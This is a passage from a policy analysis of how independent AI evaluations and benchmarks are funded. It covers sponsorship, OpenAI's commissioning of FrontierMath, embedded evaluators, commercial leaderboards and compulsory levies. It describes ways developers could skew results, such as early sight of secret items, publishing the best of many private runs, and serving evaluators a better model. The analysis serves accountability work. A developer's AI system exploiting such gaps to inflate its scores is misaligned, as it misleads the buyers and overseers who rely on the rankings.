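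MLCommons has grown quickly on this model, as the tax data in ProPublica's *Mlcommons Association* show.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Surplus or deficit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.37 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| 2021 | 2.32 | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 2.99 | 1.69 | 1.30 |
| 2023 | 4.14 | 2.91 | 1.23 |
| 2024 | 7.82 | 8.17 | −0.35 |

In 2024, MLCommons received $7.5 million from what US tax forms call program services and nothing from donations. The data don't separate dues from other services. Raising that much from dues alone would take about 84 large companies paying $90,000 each, and many members pay $18,000 or nothing, so MLCommons probably also earns money from other work.

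If one large company leaves, MLCommons loses $90,000, or about 1% of its 2024 revenue. In the 20-country example, the largest payer's exit removed 12.5% of the budget. When many members pay a flat fee, no single company has much leverage from threatening to leave. But the members sell into the same market, so a slump in AI spending could drive out many of them at once. At the end of 2024, MLCommons had net assets of $4.6 million, enough to cover less than seven months at that year's rate of spending.

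Joining fees are a less obvious weakness because companies pay them only once. Ten large companies that join in the same year pay $1.8 million in their first year and $900,000 in their second, even if none leaves. A consortium that uses joining fees to pay permanent staff therefore needs new members every year.

### Sponsorship at ARC Prize

ARC Prize's founders, Mike Knoop and François Chollet, paid for all its work in 2024. Individual donors followed, and then five AI labs agreed to sponsor ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize earmarked the new money for more and better games, the software behind them, and outreach to researchers. That does not cover testing each year's models, and testing GPT-6 Astra alone cost about $358,500.

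The labs get a benchmark whose scores they can advertise. ARC Prize acknowledges that developers use its scores at product launches and that start-ups use them to raise money, and it gives verified models a badge. This publicity is a reason to sponsor the benchmark, but it also gives each sponsor a stake in the scores.

ARC Prize promises in its *Official Testing Policy* that sponsors get no privileged access to secret tasks and no "special influence over the development of our benchmarks, roadmap, or methodologies". Sponsors also cannot delay a result, which ARC Prize publishes within 30 days of a new model's release, or within 30 days of finishing the test if the model is already public. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must disclose it and stay out of decisions about testing that lab or publishing its results.

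On its fundraising page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, ARC Prize offered "select donors" the chance to join advisory groups on the criteria for future benchmarks. Significant contributors might also be invited to join the board. The text dates from early 2025, before ARC-AGI-2 came out, but it was still online in March 2026.

ARC Prize may have forgotten to update the page. An advisory seat for a philanthropist with no stake in AI would probably do little harm, but a seat for a sponsoring lab would be hard to reconcile with the policy. The rule on personal interests wouldn't fully solve the problem, because it covers only decisions about testing a particular lab. ARC Prize decides what the next benchmark will measure before that, and the decision affects every lab. A company whose models were good at visual puzzles could gain from a more visual benchmark without altering any scores.

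The same page quotes Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, as a personal supporter. METR would refuse a gift from him under its rule on employees of the leading developers. One such donation is unlikely to change a benchmark, but the two organisations differ on whose money they will accept.

### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

A company can also commission a benchmark. In 2024 Anthropic announced a programme to pay outside organisations to develop benchmarks of advanced AI abilities, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic aims to fix one of the biggest problems in AI*.

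Epoch AI presented FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI was paying for it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI. In January 2025 a user of the online forum LessWrong complained that many people, including contractors who worked on the problems, had not known about the funding.

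Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors about OpenAI's role. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing that role until around the time of the o3 launch. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It could see the questions and solutions for most of them, and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them.

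Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by comparing several versions of a model and releasing the one that scores best, or by finding out which kinds of mathematics need more work. OpenAI's rivals did not have the problems, so they could not do either.

When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on an earlier set of 180 problems, so the difference in scores isn't evidence of cheating. But for four months, readers had only OpenAI's own figure for a test that OpenAI had sponsored and owned.

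Epoch responded by setting aside 50 of the 300 problems and withholding their solutions from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other 250, readers would have reason to suspect that it had seen the answers. Fifty problems make a rather blunt check, however. Suppose a model's true score is 25% on both sets. By chance alone, the two scores would typically differ by

> √(0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.067

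or about 6.7 percentage points. A gap would have to reach roughly 13 points, twice that amount, before it looked suspicious. The held-out problems could therefore expose a model that had memorised a large share of the answers but would probably miss a modest advantage.

Epoch AI also now commits to disclosing any industry sponsorship of its research and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. If Epoch had followed that rule in 2024, mathematicians could have decided whether to write problems for OpenAI, and readers could have considered the funding when judging the o3 score.

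OpenAI remained a client of Epoch, which in 2026 audited the data in FrontierMath for it and worked on a verifier for the benchmark's collection of open problems. Epoch also lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI, and a small pilot for a new Anthropic benchmark in 2024. Epoch's policy is to charge at least what industry consultants would, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients, and to use any profit mainly for public research.

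Having several corporate clients makes Epoch less dependent on any one of them, but four of the leading developers it ranks have been clients since 2024. Each contract ends when Epoch delivers the work, and the next one depends on a company wanting something else. Such contracts are a poor way to fund a yearly comparison, because a developer may want a better test this year and have no use for a repeat next year.

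### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators, which has created another kind of commissioned work. These evaluators study unreleased models and internal safety practices over weeks or months, and who pays them varies by evaluator.

Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said it was paying because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money "should come from pooled or government sources". The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

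Anthropic also says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that the evaluators it chooses should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets this standard. Its yearly revenue is about $70 billion, and Anthropic's entire $1 billion would add only about 0.3% a year even if all of it went to Accenture. The specialists who do the work may feel more dependent, since a large contract can decide the size of their unit.

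The bigger problem is that Accenture makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to bring Anthropic's Claude models to corporate customers, and Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. A damning assessment of Claude could reduce Accenture's sales. On the day Anthropic announced the evaluation deal, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture doesn't appear to meet.

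METR uses its own money. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and access close to that of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, has less access and needs approval to publish.

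Three arrangements at one company are too few to establish that an evaluator gets better terms by refusing the company's money, though the comparison might suggest it. METR also had a longer record of reviewing Anthropic's work, which it could use in bargaining. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, still have doubts about METR even though it refuses payment, and point to its personal ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

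OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR takes no money from AI companies, while Apollo generally charges a market rate for its work. At least two of the contracts are too short to justify hiring permanent staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

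Goodfire's role looks the most like ordinary consulting. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the arrangement to contract work. The article also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If a client might one day buy a start-up, the start-up has a reason to please that client, regardless of what it is paid for the assessment.

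NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised access like an employee's, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview and approves what Transluce may see. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI. Apollo secured the right to describe the limits on its work in public, including any refusal by OpenAI to confirm what employees said.

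Anthropic's planned share of the Accenture effort averages at least $200 million a year, more than ten times the most expensive version of the worked budget. But that money will pay for a close look at Anthropic's own systems. AI companies have much less reason to fund an annual benchmark that might rank a competitor's model first.

### Free use of the models

Developers can also give an evaluator free use of their models. This is often the easiest gift to arrange, because it involves no payment and the evaluator needs the models anyway. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* records that AI companies had given METR compute credits and access to non-public models. ARC Prize accepts credits from any sponsor if they come without conditions and it can disclose them.

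Free credits save the most money on models that are expensive to test. In the mixed version of the worked budget, four costly models account for $3 million of the $3.8 million spent on runs. If their developers supplied free credits, the programme would have to pay only $800,000 for the other sixteen. Donating credits normally costs a developer less than their retail price, because the developer pays only to operate the model.

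The evaluator loses this saving if the developer lets the credits expire, perhaps after a poor ranking. Testing one expensive model costs $750,000, so an evaluator that loses its credits halfway through a round must find that money quickly or leave out a leading system.

A developer that gives an evaluator free credits also knows which account is doing the testing, and could in principle give that account a better version of the model, or more computing per answer, than ordinary customers get. The evaluator can check for this by running a sample of the tasks through an anonymous paid account and comparing the results.

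Credits also distort reported costs unless the evaluator prices them properly. ARC Prize reports costs at retail rates, so its figures show what a customer would pay, regardless of who covered the bill. That is more useful to readers than the amount the evaluator paid. The programme's accounts should show the donated amount separately, so that members know what the next round would cost without it.

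Credits, like earmarked gifts, are most safely used for extras such as repeat runs or additional languages, which a programme can lose without dropping a model from the ranking.

### Investors and customers behind Arena and Artificial Analysis

A benchmark can also be a business. Arena, called LMArena until January 2026, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors to its website type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and Arena uses the votes to rank the models. Visitors write the tasks and grade the answers for free, so Arena avoids two major costs that other benchmarks face.

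Investors put $100 million into Arena in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025, and by December its customers were spending at a rate of more than $30 million a year. That would more than cover even the $19.5 million programme.

The investors valued Arena at about 57 times its yearly sales, a price that makes sense only if those sales multiply. The developers on Arena's leaderboard have the strongest reason to buy its data, because they want to know how people will react to their models. Arena's best customers are therefore likely to be the companies with the most to gain from a high rank. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that Arena's private testing had already favoured a few large developers.

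Artificial Analysis, founded by Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron, runs standard tests on many models and publishes an index of their scores, along with their prices and speeds. AI Grant, an investment programme run by Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, was an early backer. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to companies that are choosing AI systems, and private tests to companies that make them. Its founders say nobody can pay for a place on the public ranking. They also say they test models through accounts that developers can't link to Artificial Analysis, to check that it gets the same model as everyone else.

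A bank that subscribes to an evaluator's ranking to choose a model wants the ranking to be accurate and will cancel if the scores mislead it. A developer that buys a private test also wants accurate results for its own engineers, but would prefer flattering results in public. An evaluator's ranking should therefore be more trustworthy the more of its income comes from subscribers. Readers can judge this only if the evaluator publishes how much it earns from each source.

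Both companies publish free rankings partly because the rankings attract paying customers. This can last for years, but if the rankings stop helping to sell the paid products, the companies can put them behind a paywall or drop subjects that no customer asks about. A ranking of models in Kiswahili would be an early candidate for removal, because few paying customers need it. Investors can also sell either company to a developer or a cloud provider, and the users whose votes built the ranking would have no say in the sale.

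### What a programme gains by taking company money

Company money is plentiful and arrives quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his pledge on 12 September 2026. The Accenture deal followed six days later, and by 15 October METR's staff were working inside Anthropic. By contrast, Congress may not finish the US budget until months after the fiscal year has begun.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, argues that developers' internal teams understand their systems best, while outsiders bring independent methods and knowledge of fields such as biology. It acknowledges that there are few capable assessors and calls for "sustainable funding models". Developers' engineers could use their inside knowledge to help a benchmark in modest ways, such as reporting a faulty test set-up or explaining why a model had stopped responding. An evaluator can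 get this help without taking any money, because a developer that cares about its score will want the errors fixed.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that when companies can shop around for an evaluator, evaluators have a reason to be lenient to win repeat business. This arrangement is called issuer-pays, a term from the credit rating industry, where the seller of a bond chooses and pays the agency that rates it. Dues and sponsorship create a milder conflict of interest because the money comes from several rivals, and none of them chooses the evaluator alone.

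Because payment is voluntary, developers can also stop paying. A developer that expects to rank first will readily sponsor the next round, but one that expects to rank eighth may not. Over several years, the programme could come to rely on the companies it ranks highest. Even an honest evaluator would then have trouble convincing anyone that the money had not influenced the scores.

Companies can reduce this problem by paying several years' funding in advance. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust and can't take it back. Separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends early. The board can therefore rule against Meta without risking this year's budget, although it still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

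The same sum would provide about $21.7 million a year for six years, slightly more than the most expensive version of the worked budget. But if the cost of runs tripled every year, the money would run out during the third round. The trustees would have to set a spending limit for each round. Several developers would also have to contribute, because few readers would believe a ranking of AI companies that only one of them had funded.

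## Compulsory fees paid into a common fund

If the law requires developers to pay a fee, they can't opt out, even if they expect to rank badly. A compulsory fee also spares taxpayers the cost, and it can prevent the companies under test from choosing their evaluator. Drug regulation and the oversight of auditors have relied on compulsory fees for decades, so there is some evidence on how they work.

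### From the law to the evaluator's payment

A law first has to define which companies must pay. It needs a measure that they can't easily manipulate, such as revenue or spending on AI, and usually a threshold that exempts small firms.

A formula then sets each company's fee in one of two ways. Under a fixed rate, every company pays the same percentage of its revenue or spending, so the fund grows and shrinks with the industry. Under a shared bill, the administrator sets a budget and divides it among the companies. If the budget is $20 million, a company with a quarter of the industry's revenue owes $5 million, and it would still owe $5 million if every company's revenue doubled.

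An administrator collects the fees in advance and penalises companies that don't pay. A separate committee, on which developers have no vote, then chooses the evaluator. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, supports this arrangement.

Finally, the administrator pays for completed work, whatever the result. Kalkar and colleagues would tie payment to stages such as finishing data collection, handing over evidence that others can inspect, and submitting the final assessment. They would forbid extra pay for a favourable result or for finding more failures, since an evaluator paid per failure would have a reason to exaggerate.

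A small evaluator would struggle with payment on completion because it has to buy the model runs first. Runs cost $15 million in the most expensive version of the worked budget, while METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million. The administrator would have to advance the money for runs and hold back only the evaluator's own fee until the work is done.

### Two proposals for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) bases its model on the inspection of steam boilers. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of the inspection bodies that now check cars and medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie want AI companies to act before a disaster happens in their industry.

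The proposed AI Assessment Fund would be voluntary at first. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and supply the first money. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. That contribution is estimated at $10 million to $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their auditors. Donors could also add to the fund.

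An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and the fund would choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie would also require assessors to switch companies after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. These rules deal with favouritism, but as long as the fund is voluntary, a company that dislikes its assessor can stop contributing.

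Kalkar and colleagues want a law to make payment compulsory. They argue that developers should pay for verification because they profit from their products and know most about the risks. Companies that use AI systems built by others would contribute later, as the demand for testing them grows. The fee would depend on how much evaluation a company's models are likely to need and on the company's size. A public body would approve the budget and fees, and the fund would publish an independent audit of its accounts every year.

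The fund would have five accounts.

| Account | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| Core verification | Assessments of particular AI systems |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, responses to incidents, and retests after a company fixes a fault |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Open, time-limited grants for training, reusable methods and tests of evaluators' skills |
| Public reporting | Summaries of findings across many assessments |
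| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits and appeals |

Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto spending from the protected reserve. Without that rule, a company could block a repeat test that might confirm an embarrassing result.

Evaluators would bid for each assessment by submitting a plan. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would first reject bids without adequate expertise or security, then compare the prices of the rest. A company could challenge the choice by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't propose a replacement. The administrator that pays the evaluator wouldn't need to see the findings.

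The two plans differ most in how they set the total. Koivula and Tlaie would set a fee rate and spend whatever it raises, while Kalkar and colleagues would charge enough to cover the cost of the work. The second approach is easier to defend to the companies that pay, though Kalkar and colleagues don't estimate that cost.

### What a 0.05% levy would raise

Koivula and Tlaie's range of $10 million to $50 million comes from applying 0.05% to total capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company. Spending has since grown far beyond that. By the Financial Times's count after first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% in a year. At the proposed rate, the four would owe:

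> 0.05% × $725 billion = $362.5 million

This is an upper bound for those plans, because the total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and other things besides developing general-purpose AI. The levy could still pay for a great deal of testing.

| Yearly cost or budget | Amount | Share of $362.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Worked budget, cheapest version | $2.8 million | 0.8% |
| MLCommons, spending in 2024 | $8.2 million | 2.3% |
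| METR, spending in 2024 | $8.2 million | 2.3% |
| US government's AI testing centre, 2026 maximum | $10 million | 2.8% |
| Worked budget, most expensive version | $19.5 million | 5.4% |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2025/26 | £66 million | About a quarter |

If only 6% of the $725 billion counted as AI development, the levy would still raise about $21.8 million, enough for the most expensive version of the benchmark. A levy for the benchmark alone could be far lower, about 0.003% of the four companies' capital spending. The rest of Koivula and Tlaie's levy would fund its main purpose, assessments of individual companies.

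However, capital spending is a poor base for the fee. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and rent is a running cost, so they could owe little while ranking near the top of the benchmark. Amazon would owe a large sum for data centres that its customers use for many purposes.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the oversight of advanced AI, has a better measure. It counts what a company spends on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether accountants treat the money as an investment or a running cost. This figure determines which companies the bill covers, but it could also be the basis for a levy. But someone would have to check the companies' figures, while listed companies already publish their capital spending.

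### How the US pays for its audit overseer

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's. Koivula and Tlaie write that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. The PCAOB inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and the listed companies pay for most of its work.

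According to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*, the fee covers the board's budget minus what the board collects in registration and annual fees. Companies generally pay only if their average stock market value exceeds $75 million, and the largest pay the most. The 2026 fee was $306.0 million, of which listed companies owed $280.3 million and brokers and dealers owed the rest (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*). The board's total budget was $362.1 million, almost exactly what the 0.05% levy would raise.

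The PCAOB's fee is a good precedent for collecting money but a weaker one for assigning evaluators. It pays for inspecting auditors, but each listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor. An AI fund that copied only the PCAOB would pay for checks on the evaluators' work, but evaluators would still depend on the companies that hire them.

The fee doesn't free the board from politics either. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, has to approve both the budget and the fee, according to its order on the 2026 figures. In January 2026 it approved a budget 9.4% smaller and a fee 18.4% smaller than the year before. Its chairman argued in *Statement on PCAOB 2026 Budget* (Atkins, 2026) that the fee "functions as a tax" and that control of the budget is a crucial check on the board's authority.

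Requiring approval of a benchmark's budget makes sense because a body that can bill companies without limit has little reason to economise. But whoever approves the budget can also cut it in response to an unwelcome ranking. Approving the money for three rounds at a time would weaken that threat.

### Drug companies' fees and the speed of approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether new drugs may go on sale. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund its reviews of their clinical trials. In return, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines for its decisions. Congress must renew the arrangement every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates new goals with the industry.

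The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001. The deadlines and the extra reviewers the fees paid for probably both helped.

The effect on safety is less clear. GAO found that safety problems had led companies to withdraw about 3.5% of new drugs approved from 1993 to 2000, compared with 3.1% of those approved in the eight years before the fees. Withdrawals are so rare that a few drugs could account for the difference.

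Two studies from 2008 came to more definite conclusions. The economists Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew had led to the loss of at most 56,000. Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of their data, and the number of withdrawn drugs was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

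Both studies could be right, because faster approval can help patients overall while a rush at the deadline causes some mistakes. Carpenter and his colleagues compared drugs that the same fee-funded agency had reviewed, so their result suggests that the deadlines caused the mistakes more than the fees did. But drug companies had helped negotiate those deadlines. AI developers would probably ask for scores in time for a product launch, so the law governing a benchmark should keep them out of decisions about the timetable.

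### British skilled-person reviews

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order an independent expert review of a firm it regulates. Either the FCA or the firm appoints the expert, called a "skilled person", and the firm pays in both cases. When the FCA appoints the expert, the firm pays for a reviewer it did not choose, which is the aim of the AI proposals.

The FCA uses these reviews for particular firms, so they are a poor way to pay for a yearly comparison, but they would suit a dispute within one. If a model scored 80% on old public items and 50% on equally difficult held-out ones, a regulator could order an expert to search the model's training data for the public items at the developer's expense. Kalkar and colleagues would use a panel that had no part in the original assessment and pay it from the protected reserve, so that a second opinion doesn't depend on collecting a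 new fee.

### What the laws require developers to pay for

Several American laws and one prominent bill deal with outside testing of AI. None of them creates a common fund for evaluations.

| Law or bill | What developers pay for | Who chooses the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory | The company, if it wants an assessment |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit from 2028 | Probably the company |
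| New York RAISE Act | The cost of administering the law | Nobody, as it requires no outside audit |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Their own audits and assessments, plus a registration fee | The company, in some cases from a licensed list |

California's law, signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set up a system by 2028 for recognising qualified evaluators. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any company to hire an evaluator. Evaluators may accept payment "at reasonable market rates" from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But the issuer-pays problem remains, because the company still chooses whom to hire next time.

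The Illinois law requires the largest developers to undergo an audit. Kalkar and colleagues report that it requires auditors to be competent and "financially independent" of those companies, but names no authority to approve the auditors. Developers will presumably hire their own auditors.

Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, companies with annual revenue above $500 million whose advanced models operate at least partly in New York must pay a share of the regulator's costs. From 1 January 2027, they may not develop or offer such models in the state unless they have paid their share and filed a disclosure statement. The penalty for not paying equals the fee owed, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, so the threat of losing access to New York is the stronger incentive to pay.

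The law requires companies to pay "in pro rata shares" but doesn't specify what the shares depend on. Mondaq's *What New York Virtual Currency Licensees Should Know* describes how the same state department already charges cryptocurrency firms in two parts. One part depends on the value of a firm's transactions and the assets it holds for customers, and the other is an equal share of the remaining cost. The department bills firms quarterly based on estimates and corrects the total at the end of the year. A similar system would let an AI regulator pay its staff before it knew the year's exact costs.

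An earlier version of the New York bill required developers to hire outside auditors. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed that duty and later added the fee, which pays for the regulator. New York is also setting up an independent centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced AI systems, but its $55 million comes from "donations and capital", according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law limits the fee to the cost of administering its own requirements, so the state would probably have to amend the law before charging developers for a benchmark.

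The federal FRONTIER Act goes further on testing and would require a yearly audit of every developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would also need a government-licensed evaluator to assess their handling of catastrophic risks at least every six months. The government could order extra assessments to check earlier findings, much as the FCA does.

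In all these cases the developer would pick and hire the evaluator, though the bill's rules would discourage obvious favours. Payment for the yearly audit couldn't depend on the outcome, and a licensed evaluator could lose its licence if it lost its independence from the industry. The GAO would report every year on whether evaluators were independent. The compulsory government fee would cover only the registry of developers. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July 2026.

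### Why an audit fund doesn't automatically pay for a benchmark

An audit examines one company's system or safety practices, so it makes sense to charge that company. A public benchmark has no such obvious payer because it covers many companies. Compulsory fees can fund either, but a law that funds audits won't necessarily lead to a ranking.

Under the fund Kalkar and colleagues propose, each finding would apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use, and they warn against extending it to a whole model family or brand. The company and the oversight body would receive the full report. The public would get a short statement of the result and its limits, along with anonymous summaries across many assessments. These rules are sensible for a school deciding whether an AI tutor is safe in its classrooms, but a ministry couldn't use the findings to learn which of 20 models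 translates best into Kiswahili.

The rules for choosing evaluators would also need to change. Rotation keeps an auditor from growing too close to a company, but a benchmark that changes evaluators every year could lose its software, its secret test items and its link to earlier scores. A term of three rounds would be safer, with the old and new evaluators overlapping before any handover. Challenges to the evaluator should close before the round begins, because if each of 20 developers could challenge at any time, one of them could delay everyone's results.

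None of Kalkar and colleagues' five accounts fits a benchmark well. The core verification account pays for individual assessments, and the grants for shared methods are time-limited. A legislature could add a sixth account for an annual comparison, with a fixed sum and first claim on the fund's income. Otherwise a serious incident at one company could use up the year's money, and the benchmark would be easy to postpone.

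### Fees that favour large firms

A flat fee burdens a small developer more than it burdens Google. The usual solution is to exempt small firms, as the FRONTIER Act's thresholds do. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, co-sponsor Scott Franklin says the bill covers "only the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models".

The formula still matters for the companies above the threshold. Suppose eight developers share a $10 million bill, with $6 million divided by revenue and $4 million divided equally. A company with 40% of their combined revenue pays $2.9 million, and one with 1% pays $560,000. The larger company has 40 times the revenue but pays only about five times as much. Dividing the whole bill by revenue would remove this advantage but, as with the formula for countries, would make the fund rely more on its largest payer.

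A threshold can also create a sudden jump in fees. If a 0.05% levy applies to all of a company's AI spending once it passes $1 billion, a company that spends $1.1 billion owes $550,000, while one that spends $999 million owes nothing. Charging only for spending above $1 billion cuts the first company's bill to $50,000. The benchmark should also include exempt companies' models, because a ranking that left out promising start-ups would protect the large firms that paid for it.

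### Developers abroad

New York's law applies to models that operate in the state, wherever the developer is based. The state can enforce it against a company that sells access to its model by threatening the company's local business. Enforcement is harder for downloadable models such as DeepSeek's, whose developer may have no office or customers in the country that wants to charge it.

The programme could test those models even if their developers don't pay, because it can download them without permission. The paying developers would then be subsidising tests of their foreign competitors and might well complain. But leaving out the non-payers' models would do more harm, because buyers could no longer compare free and paid models.

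When several countries take part, they also have to avoid charging for the same spending more than once. If 20 countries each imposed a 0.05% levy on worldwide spending, a developer would owe 1% of its spending. The four large firms would together owe $7.25 billion a year on the $725 billion they planned to spend. The countries could instead agree on one levy collected by a single administrator, or each could charge developers only for their local sales.

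A levy on foreign companies can also provoke their government. Canada dropped its tax on large technology companies' digital revenue in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A benchmark fee would be far smaller and apply to domestic developers too, but most of the money would still come from American companies. A group of countries without the United States should have enough public money available to complete a benchmark round if it has to suspend the fee.

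### A fund that depends on the industry's size

A fixed-rate levy makes the fund's income as volatile as AI investment. At 0.05%, the four large firms would have owed about $205 million on their 2025 capital spending and would owe $362.5 million on their 2026 plans. If spending then fell back to the 2025 level, the fund would lose 43% of its income in a year. The benchmark would still be funded if it had first claim on the money, but a fund that had hired permanent staff during the boom would have to make deep cuts.

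A fixed rate also gives the fund a financial interest in the industry's growth, because a run of poor scores that discouraged investors would reduce next year's levy. No single benchmark is likely to have that much influence, but critics could fairly object to the incentive. A shared bill would remove it, since the fund would collect the same amount whether the industry grew or shrank.

If some companies failed, the rest would have to cover their share of the cost. If the failed companies accounted for half the industry's revenue, the others' fees would double, probably while their own sales were falling, and they would press the legislature for relief. A reserve equal to the cost of one round would give the programme a year to cut its budget before raising anyone's fee.

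## How funders can influence results, and the evidence that they do

Every funder, even one required by law to pay, prefers some results to others. A funder rarely has to change a score to get a result it likes, because it can influence a benchmark round at seven points, often without bad faith.

| Point in the round | What a funder can do | Does it take bad faith? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of subjects | Pay for the tests it cares about | No |
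| Access to models | Supply some models free or early, and leave the evaluator to pay for the rest | No |
| Early sight of items | Learn what the secret tasks look like | Seeing them doesn't; training on them does |
| Repeated private attempts | Test many versions of a model and publish the best score | No, if the rules allow it |
| Timing and wording of publication | Ask for a delay or a milder summary | Sometimes, though a request to fix an error is legitimate |
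| Retirement of items | Argue for dropping tasks on which its systems do badly | Sometimes, though flawed tasks should go |
| Renewal of the grant | Stop paying after an unwelcome result | No, since funders' priorities change |

The choice of subjects can change which model wins even when every score is correct. Suppose model A scores 80% on coding and 60% on translation, while model B scores 70% and 75%. If coding counts for 70% of the total, A leads 74 to 71.5. If translation counts for 70%, B leads 73.5 to 66. A software company that pays for extra coding tasks gives coding more weight and so helps A, though it may be paying only because its engineers want to know about coding.

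Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, argue that AI benchmarking harms smaller laboratories and some groups of users through practices that are normal and individually defensible. Similarly, in the market simulation by Dave and colleagues, developers learn which investments raise their scores fastest, and the scores drift away from what users need, even though the developers do not plan to game the tests. The simulation's design partly builds in this outcome, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that real markets behave this way.

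### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence on paying an inspector comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how private auditors were hired and paid.

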